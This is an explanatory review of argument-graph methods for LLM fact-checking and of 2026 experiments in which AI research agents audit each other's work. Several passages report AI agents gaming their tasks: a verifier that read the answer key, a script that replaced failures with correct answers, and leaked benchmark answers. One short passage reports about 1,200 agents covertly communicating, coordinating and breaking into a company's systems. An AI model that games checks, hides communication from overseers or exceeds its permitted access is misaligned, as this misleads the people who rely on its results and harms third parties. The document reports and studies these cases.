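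Debate accuracy depended heavily on which model defended the correct answer. When Llama defended it against Phi on TruthfulClaim, the judge was right 82–84% of the time. When the roles were reversed, that dropped to 59–68%. Outside an experiment, nobody knows in advance which answer is correct, so nobody can assign it to the better debater. The best debate results therefore probably overstate debate's accuracy in practice, and MArgE's advantage there may be larger than the comparison suggests.

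One-layer graphs needed about half as many output tokens (units of text models write) as the debates, but the scorer had to read about eight times as much. Ng and colleagues estimate that scoring several arguments at once would cut this reading by 70%, perhaps with a small loss of accuracy.

### Training models to argue within the graph

ArgLLMs and MArgE use models that were not trained for the task. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, train one model to score arguments and another to write them. Their method, ITA, always gives the claim a starting strength of 0.5, so the verdict depends only on the listed arguments and their scores. It also allows a third verdict, "uncertain", when the claim's final strength is between 1/3 and 2/3. A final strength of 1/3 or less means "false", and 2/3 or more means "true".

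The scorer is trained on claims whose correct verdict is known. DF-QuAD's formulas are differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in each argument's score would move the claim closer to that verdict, and adjust the scorer accordingly. The writer is trained by reinforcement learning, with points for arguments that lead to the right verdict. For a true claim, the writer receives 100 points if the final strength is at least 2/3, 0 points if it is 1/3, and −100 points if it is 0.

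Freedman and colleagues tested ITA with the open model Qwen3-8B on 750 general and controversial claims and 1,746 real-world claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC. The AVeriTeC results in the table are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracies for the three verdicts.

| Method | General and controversial claims | AVeriTeC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question, untrained | 63.5% | 45.4% |
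| Direct question, best trained version for each set | 65.9% | 48.5% |
| Graph, untrained | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Graph, trained writer | 59.1% | 42.6% |
| Graph, trained scorer | 67.7% | 46.0% |
| Graph, both trained | 66.8% | 45.8% |

Training the scorer helped much more than training the writer. Training both did not help further, perhaps because the scorer had learned from a different model's arguments.

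A score that helps produce the right verdict is not necessarily a good measure of an argument's quality. Training made the scorer in the table better at reaching verdicts but worse at ranking arguments. On arguments whose order of quality was known, the correlation between its ranking and that order was 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the untrained model. Also training it on rankings and paraphrases raised the correlation to 0.92 but lowered accuracy on the general and controversial claims to 58.4%.

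### When a framework helps and when it does not

Han, Xiong and Ma compared several of these methods in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (November 2026), using a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The first task, with 2,186 test cases, was to predict the outcomes of debates, US Supreme Court cases and Wikipedia deletion discussions from the transcripts.

An ArgLLM did badly here because it writes one argument for and one against without following what each participant said. Han and colleagues therefore designed Qnt-Arg, in which the model writes arguments from each participant's position. Qnt-Arg scores the arguments and the arrows between them separately. A *decision model*, built to choose between fixed answers, gives the claim its starting score.

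| Method, with two layers of arguments where there is a graph | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| ArgLLM | 64.6% |
| Direct question to DeepSeek | 74.4% |
| Direct question to the decision model | 77.0% |
| Qnt-Arg with a neutral start and combined scores | 72.4% |
| Full Qnt-Arg | 78.4% |
| Same graph and scores, but DeepSeek decides | 75.1% |

The fourth row differs from the first mainly in how the model builds the arguments, so following the speakers seems to add nearly 8 points. The graph still scores lower than asking the model directly. The full version scores only 1.4 points higher than the decision model that supplies its starting score. Adding the graph helped most when the decision model's confidence was low. When its confidence was at least 80%, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

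DF-QuAD also did better than DeepSeek when DeepSeek read the same graph and made the decision itself. This is some of the best evidence that the formal calculation is useful beyond the list of arguments.

The second task was to check facts against retrieved web pages. An earlier method, ArgRAG, builds a weighted graph from the retrieved passages. With ten passages, it was 3.5 to 15.7 points less accurate than giving the passages directly to DeepSeek. Han and colleagues' method, Qlt-Arg, uses the grounded rule instead. A decision model rates each passage's credibility, and where two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. DeepSeek then receives every passage, along with its rating and whether the rule accepts it, and gives the answer.

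In one case, the question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline said it had, but the article below it said the hole was a tear caused by vomiting. Qlt-Arg gave the article a higher rating than the headline, and DeepSeek, which had answered "yes" without the graph, correctly answered "no" with it.

Such cases were fairly rare. With ten passages, the rule accepted all of them for 73% to 94% of the questions, depending on the dataset, so for those questions the graph could not help DeepSeek choose among the passages. When Han and colleagues used Qlt-Arg only for questions where the rule left a passage out, it improved on plain retrieval in all six settings, by 0.2 to 3.1 points.

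Few of these experiments involve science. TruthfulClaim, StrategyClaim and AVeriTeC mostly test general or public facts, and MedClaim tests established medical knowledge. In the debate task, the model has to identify the winner, who may not have been right. None of the tests requires a model to decide between conflicting experiments such as Lab A's and Lab B's, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well a model would do that.

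### Changing one argument to change the verdict

People can *contest* a verdict by changing a score in the graph or adding an argument to it. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, an ArgLLM wrongly rejects a claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. A user notices that the argument is fallacious and lowers its score to 0.5, which changes the verdict to "true". If the claim had started at 0.5 and had one supporter of strength 0.7, this change would have raised the claim's strength from 0.40 to 0.60.

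Under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument on the claim's side provably never lowers the claim's strength, and raising the score of an argument on the other side never increases it. The same holds for adding an argument. However, the claim's strength may not change at all. For example, if another attacker already has a strength of 1, weakening a fallacious attacker leaves the claim's strength the same. Quadratic energy gives a stronger guarantee.

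This lets a user trace a verdict, but the user can lower the score of a sound argument just as easily. A small change in strength can also change the verdict if it crosses the threshold. In one of Han and colleagues' debates, about drugs in sport, the claim that one side won had a strength of 0.526. Without the influence of two rebuttals, it would have been 0.492, changing the verdict.

An ArgLLM builds a new graph for each claim, so a user's correction to one graph does not carry over to the next. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) address this in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*. Their system, ArgEval, uses clinical guidelines for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, to build one reusable graph for each treatment option. Each argument has conditions that determine when it applies. For example, one attacking argument applies only if the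 tumour involves parts of the brain with critical functions or the patient's score for general functioning is below 50. Correcting this argument changes the recommendation for every patient who meets its conditions. Reusable graphs would suit a shared scientific record, but a mistaken correction would also affect every case that meets the conditions.

### Whether the graph shows how the model reached its view

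Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects how a system reached its answer. An ArgLLM's verdict is faithful to its graph, because anyone can recalculate it from the graph. But the graph may not be faithful to the model. *RFEval* notes that a model's text need not correspond to its internal computation, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models lack access to the processes that produce their answers.

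In an ArgLLM, the language model is instructed to argue both for and against a claim, whichever side it favours, though it may decline to argue a side if it has no convincing argument. If the model also rates the claim, that rating may rest on reasons that are not in the graph. Editing an argument changes the verdict because the formula calculates the verdict using the argument's score. This would happen even if the argument had played no part in the model's own opinion.

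ITA removes part of the problem by starting every claim at 0.5. But its scorer receives the claim along with each argument, and its training rewards correct verdicts. The scorer could therefore learn to give higher scores to arguments for the verdict it would predict from the claim alone. The poor ranking of arguments is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

How the model came up with an argument may not matter much for a shared scientific claim. Readers can judge Lab A's argument without knowing how its staff thought of it. The scores are more troubling because they are the model's assessments and come without reasons that a reader could dispute.

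### Invented evidence and arbitrary scores

A model that writes arguments from memory can also invent the facts in them. MArgE has another model score the arguments, and in one example that model gave two poor arguments only 0.05. But a scorer that works from memory can judge only whether an argument sounds right. In the Kepler example, an appeal to missing records scored 0.70, although missing records are hardly evidence that no ban existed. In Oren and Norman's evidential systems, such an argument would have no effect until someone connected it to evidence.

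ArgEval takes its arguments from guidelines and Qlt-Arg takes them from web pages, which seems better because readers can check the source. Freedman and colleagues leave the use of external sources for future versions of ITA. But ArgRAG's results show that retrieved evidence alone doesn't make a graph accurate.

The scores also depend on how researchers obtain them. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared asking the model directly for a score with three methods that generate ten responses and measure how much they vary in meaning. For GPT-4o mini on TruthfulClaim, with one layer of arguments and a starting score of 0.5 for the claim, asking directly gave 75% accuracy. The two other methods usable with this model gave 61% and 51%, the second barely better than guessing.

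Asking the model directly for a score was best, or not significantly worse than the best, in all 36 of their comparisons, though they used small models and ran each test once. This is a practical reason to prefer prompted scores, but it doesn't show that a score of 0.7 has any particular meaning. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) adjust prompted scores using the probabilities that the model assigned to the words it wrote. They report a more meaningful spread of scores, but a model can assign high probabilities to the words of a false claim.

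### Errors that models share

Using several models, as MArgE does, reduces the effect of one model's mistakes only if the others don't make the same ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, this happens at a rate of

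p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 30% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, they will both accept the same false claim about 14% of the time, compared with 9% if their errors were independent. Reducing the correlation to 0.15 would lower this only to about 12%, while keeping the correlation at 0.25 and reducing each model's error rate to 20% would lower it to 8%.

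Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Across 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found that errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family. By one method of reading the models' internal activity, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.36. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and by another method it was slightly higher.

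Other tests found similar overlap:

- *Legal questions.* *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.
- *Forecasts.* *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. For human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3.
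- *Better models.* According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

In a merged graph, a shared misconception can look like strong support. Suppose three models each give the same false argument for a claim that starts at 0.5, and each argument scores 0.7. DF-QuAD raises the claim's score to 0.99. If the program detects the duplicates and combines them, the score still reaches 0.85. A separate scorer could reject the argument, but only if it doesn't share the misconception.

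Gorbett and colleagues suggest checking for contradictions, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A program asks both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, as they would if they shared a consistent misconception.

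*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding their answers in sources, not from consensus. This seems right for scientific claims too. If three models agree that Lab B's stock was probably intact, a chemical analysis of the bottle would tell us more than asking a fourth model.

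## AI research agents checking one another's results

AI agents that do research on computers can check each other's results by rerunning the code, much as a chemist could test Lab B's bottle instead of asking for another opinion about it. In 2026 several groups let populations of these agents share a literature, and the results show which kinds of checking can change a verdict.

### A literature written by 936 agents

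The most informative case is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, dates it to 19 November 2026. Most of the figures here come from a longer account, Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026).

The experiment began in one laboratory, then grew to five and finally to 35. People chose the research topics and set up the hardware and budgets, but had to leave the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents posted 936 studies to a shared preprint server and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. About two thirds of the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models.

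Most of the experiments trained or probed open language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so another agent could check the results by running code. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. Machine-readable records are meant to link claims to evidence in this way.

### Corrections and recomputed results

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 corrections in total, often within hours of announcing a result. Agents also cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported that their main hypothesis held up. This is some evidence that rewarding null and positive results equally, as suggested earlier, helps keep null results from being hidden.

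Agents also audited headline findings by recomputing them from the saved output files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. The human teams described earlier, who tried to recompute the results in psychology articles, succeeded much less often. The two kinds of check differ, but the ledger probably made the agents' task much easier.

This kind of audit tests only the premise that the files contain the reported numbers. It cannot show that the experiment behind the files was sound.

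*How a Prediction Dies* (2026) reports a similar case in another agent society, where an agent refuted its own claim after others challenged it. The refutation went against the interests of the agent's human principal, Lei Zhenbing, who founded the project and co-wrote the paper. The data and recalculation script are public, so others can repeat the judgement.

### Faults that only the code revealed

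In the final week, one of the 35 laboratories founded the *Journal of Agent Research*. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. When its referees stopped working because the API credit had run out, the agent serving as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it found a fault in each:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
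- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

All three papers could have passed an audit of their numbers. The fault was in inferring the claimed ability from a high score, so each of the editor's objections was an undercut.

A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant.

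### Running an objection to see whether it holds

A referee's comment that a result may come from leaked answers is a candidate attack. It belongs in the graph only if answers did leak. The agents' journal provided two tests of how reliable its referees' comments were.

In the first, referees who could read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. In the editor's words, such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If a draft is equally likely to be broken or corrected, these figures imply that an objection raises the chance that it is broken only from 50% to 52%.

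The referees missed that the claim they were attacking had changed. An author who discloses a limitation and narrows the claim has conceded the objection. In an argument graph, repeating that objection attacks the old claim, which nobody is making any more. The objection would still be fair only if the new claim were also too strong.

In the second test, a guest editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data that came with the papers.

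| Referee's label | Criticisms run | Headline conclusion overturned | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major | 156 | 77 | 49% |
| Minor | 120 | 24 | 20% |

A community that treated every major criticism as a successful attack would have wrongly rejected the headline conclusion in 79 of 156 cases. Ignoring minor criticisms would have missed 24 of the 101 criticisms that overturned a conclusion. The major and minor labels are therefore useful for deciding which criticisms to test first, but they can't reliably replace the tests.

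A criticism can be correct even if it doesn't change the conclusion, because the flaw may be real but too small to matter. A script that overturns a conclusion is itself an argument, and an author should be able to attack its premise that the script tests what the referee meant.

Many of the agents' mistakes were in interpretation, which a script is less able to check. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect, the same mistake Lab B made about K. The journal flagged exaggerated claims in about three quarters of its submissions. In one case, agents plotted numbers that matched the files but wrongly described thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

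The findings about text-only judges also cast doubt on the study's best-known result. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's but much less novel. For the comparison of rigour, two Gemini models rated the text of the agents' papers and of 202 matched human preprints. On a ten-point scale, the agents led by about two points on rigour and on how well their claims matched their evidence, and trailed by 0.39 on novelty. But the researchers tried 21 other or similar set-ups for text-only judging, and all of them failed a simple check against text with scrambled words.

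Even taken at face value, the overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human papers. The replication process may explain the difference, although the first laboratory could have been unusual in other ways.

### Reviewers that read and reviewers that calculate

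Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, tried text-based review on a large scale. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first conference with AI agents as both primary authors and reviewers, though people could be co-authors. Three language models each scored the 253 complete submissions on a scale of 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to human experts, and the organisers accepted 48.

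The models' scores differed considerably, averaging 2.30 for GPT-5 and 4.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average correlation between pairs of reviewers was 0.48. On the 79 papers that people also scored, GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.91 points and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini's review of one paper described it as "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had shown only the favourable results.

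The models were better at finding contradictions within a paper. One found that the text gave an R² (a measure of how well a statistical model fits its data) of 0.0148, while a table gave 0.005. A separate program searched the web for every cited work and flagged at least one reference as suspicious in about 56% of the submissions. These flags are also only candidate attacks, since the program may have failed to find a real paper.

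Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured how much being able to run calculations helps an AI reviewer find errors. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints from astrophysics and machine learning. In the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors by reading, and 91% when it could also run code and use other tools. For mathematical errors, the figures were 55% and 71%.

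Agents could also improve without tools. GPT-5.5, which could only read, found 61% of all the errors in the astrophysics papers, the same as Claude with its tools. Planted errors of this kind leave traces in the text, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. Even an excellent reader can miss a hidden answer key because it leaves no such traces.

Automated checkers are improving quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) report in *Verifying the Verifiers* that by July 2026 one model found 99% of planted errors in papers with a single error each, while the best models about 18 months earlier missed more than two thirds of planted errors. They also checked 1,000 economics papers written by AI. According to a passage from *The Economist* that Cowen (2026) quotes in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, all of them contained errors and 842 had at least one severe error. A different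 check of 100 papers accepted by leading economics journals found a grave error in about one in ten. The two checks used different methods, so their results are only roughly comparable.

### What it means when an agent cannot replicate a paper

Reviewers can also repeat the experiment. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained an agent called Faraday to do this. They made 310 tasks by removing individual results figures from 100 papers. In each task, an agent had 60 minutes and a seventh of a graphics processor to reproduce the missing figure, so it often had to design a smaller version of the experiment.

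Another AI agent judged each attempt and scored it on five criteria, including whether the experiment tested what the paper described and whether the agent being judged had cheated. The judge could see the original figure and rerun the code. Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings from 20 human experts to check the judge. Faraday, a fairly small model that directs the larger GPT-5.5 in writing code, outscored both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of the tasks from other sciences.

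The judge's five scores separate questions that a single verdict of "failed to replicate" would combine. If the agent's small experiment left out a crucial part of the method, its failure is not evidence against the paper. But the scores measure only how well the agent did the replication, so somebody still has to decide what the result implies for the claim.

A single failure by an agent to reproduce a result is weak evidence against that result, because agents currently fail so often. *RECLAIM* (2026) found that the strongest agent reproduced 41% of machine-learning papers when it had the released code, data and trained model. Its success rate fell to 27% when it had to train the model itself, and to 12% when there was no code.

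Suppose a paper has an 80% chance of being sound, and that the agent reproduces 41% of sound papers and never reproduces an unsound one. If the agent fails, the chance that the paper is sound falls only to 70%. With the 12% success rate, it falls only to 78%. A success, at either rate, would raise it to 100%. A community that lets agents enter failed replications as attacks should therefore first require evidence of competence, such as success on a similar paper whose result nobody doubts. Lab B could use the same remedy against the experimenter's regress.

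### Shortcuts that stay on record

In all three faulty submissions to the agents' journal, agents had found ways around the task they claimed to solve. In a shared literature, other agents might copy such shortcuts, even from rejected papers.

Argument graphs do not address this problem. The grounded rule can reject a paper's claim, but the paper may stay on record, where other agents can still read its methods. The agent that withdrew its paper responded to the editor's warning by checking its own work, but that is only one case. When a community finds a cheat, it would be sensible to reject the claim and also inspect the code of every agent that had access to the cheat.

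### The audit of Saez and Zucman

The checks described so far left records that others could examine. A dispute in economics shows what happens when a challenge does not.

On 28 October 2026, the economist Tyler Cowen publicised an anonymous website called *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*. Saez and Zucman are economists known for their work on inequality and taxing the rich. Two AI agents, based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had separately audited 138 papers. A third agent tried to refute each objection and discarded those it refuted. The website listed 2,035 remaining problems and rated 147 as serious enough to change a headline number.

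One of the precise objections concerns an estimate that a minimum tax on very rich British households would raise £10 billion a year. The estimate assumes that everyone worth more than £100 million already pays income tax equal to 0.2% of their wealth. According to the audit, the study the estimate cites uses 1.2% for those worth between £100 million and £1 billion, which would reduce the revenue to about £8 billion. The objection undermines a premise, and a reader can check it by opening the cited study.

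Other problems the audit lists are closer to disagreements over method. One is that a paper assumes shareholders bear all of the corporate tax, whereas government agencies assign part of it to workers and other investors. The choice affects the result, but economists can dispute which assumption is better. Counting this disagreement alongside a wrong figure makes the total number of problems hard to interpret.

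Kelkar (2026), in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, reports that the auditor shared no data or code, so nobody could check the audit. Zucman called the post, and especially Cowen's promotion of it, a hit job, and said his own code and data were public. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argued that "replications must also be replicable" and that the missing material was reason enough to ignore the audit.

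Pielke's rule is right for the totals but too strict for the individual objections. Whether the claim about the British tax is correct depends on the cited study, not on who raised it. But the audit also reports that 97% of the larger errors with a clear direction made the papers' claims look stronger. This might show a bias in the papers, or it might show that the agents searched harder for errors of that kind. Readers would need the prompts and the discarded objections to tell the difference. The adjudicating agent does not remove this doubt, because it may share the auditors' mistakes.

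Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, released an open workflow that reruns an article's calculations from its published files. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of 4,452 cases, counting both articles and their appendices. With a rate this high, many of the discrepancies are presumably trivial, but anyone who doubts a flag can rerun the workflow.

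Kelkar expects cheap audits to help science if researchers use them cooperatively, but to produce endless papers and counter-papers if researchers use them to attack one another. Requiring every challenge to include its own evidence would slow this exchange, because critics would have to supply something others can check.

### Institutions for research agents

The first shared libraries for research agents focused on access to papers. *AgentRxiv* (2025) proposed a preprint server where agents could read other laboratories' papers as soon as they appeared. Station, the system in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), uses a reviewer agent to screen submissions to its archive. Zitnik Lab's *Claw Institute* (2026) offers a shared space where agents can also challenge claims.

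Two more ambitious proposals start from an incident in July 2026. About 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests found a hidden way to communicate, divided up the work, and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) conclude that large groups of agents will organise themselves anyway, so designers should give them institutions.

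In the Research City system, lead agents with permanent identities propose projects, and a panel of three AI judges decides which ones receive computing time. A human sets the budget and issues calls for proposals but assigns no tasks. Some lead agents are *skeptics*, who propose replications and compete for the same computing time. Skeptics never exchange messages with the agents they check, and their negative results count as contributions in the record.

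For example, several laboratories studied *growth*, or building a language model from a smaller trained one. An early paper reported a small gain but left open whether the computation used to train the small model should count. A laboratory not involved in the earlier work rebuilt the whole process and included that computation. It found a gain more than twice as large, equivalent to a computation saving of about 30%.

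Other laboratories tested the same claim without communicating, and they did not all agree. The dispute remains open, and the human in charge has issued a call to settle it. The rebuild's runs were very consistent, but that only rules out chance variation within one laboratory. The rebuild used reconstructed training data, and its baseline differed from the original paper's, so the data are one possible cause of the disagreement.

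In the same system, Asaria and colleagues kept the agents' identities separate but had them share computers. One agent found another laboratory's experiment on these computers, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited its results. Such a mistake could lead to a new form of double counting. If both laboratories had then reported the experiment, readers might have counted it as two.

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, concentrates on publishing. Agents would earn the right to submit papers by writing adequate reviews. Reviewers would come from different model families where possible and record their judgements before seeing anyone else's. The publication record would list a paper's publication separately from the current standing of its claims, and link each correction to later work that relied on the mistake. Replications and substantive challenges would also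 be rewarded.

Törnberg runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for agents that applies several of these ideas, and proposes comparing matched groups of agents under different rules. Such comparisons are needed because the credits might just as easily lead agents to write many shallow reviews.

The proposals differ on how quickly agents should share results. AgentRxiv makes papers available immediately, while Research City holds conferences at intervals so that laboratories can try different approaches first. In the 936-agent study's controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader. This result favours the slower schedule and resembles the problem in Zollman's simulations.

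### Which of these systems use an argument graph

Most of these systems let agents criticise claims without representing the criticism as a formal graph. The table also includes two systems from earlier sections for comparison.

| System | How it handles challenges | Formal argument graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 936-agent society | Reviews, chat, audits and scripts | None in Maier's account |
| Agents4Science | Scores and written reviews | No |
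| Faraday | Replications scored by a judge | No |
| Saez and Zucman audit | A graded list of problems | No |
| Research City | Funded replications and a library | No |
| MoltJournal | Reviews and corrections after publication | No |
| Lara | Typed attacks on parts of an argument | Yes, with the grounded rule |
| ArgLLMs | Arguments written and scored by a model | Yes, with numerical strengths |

ArgLLMs and Lara both use graphs, but ArgLLMs do not rerun experiments, and the research records encoded in Lara contained very few attacks. The 276 scripted criticisms from the agents' journal would be a better test of Lara, because each has a definite target and a result that another agent can reproduce.
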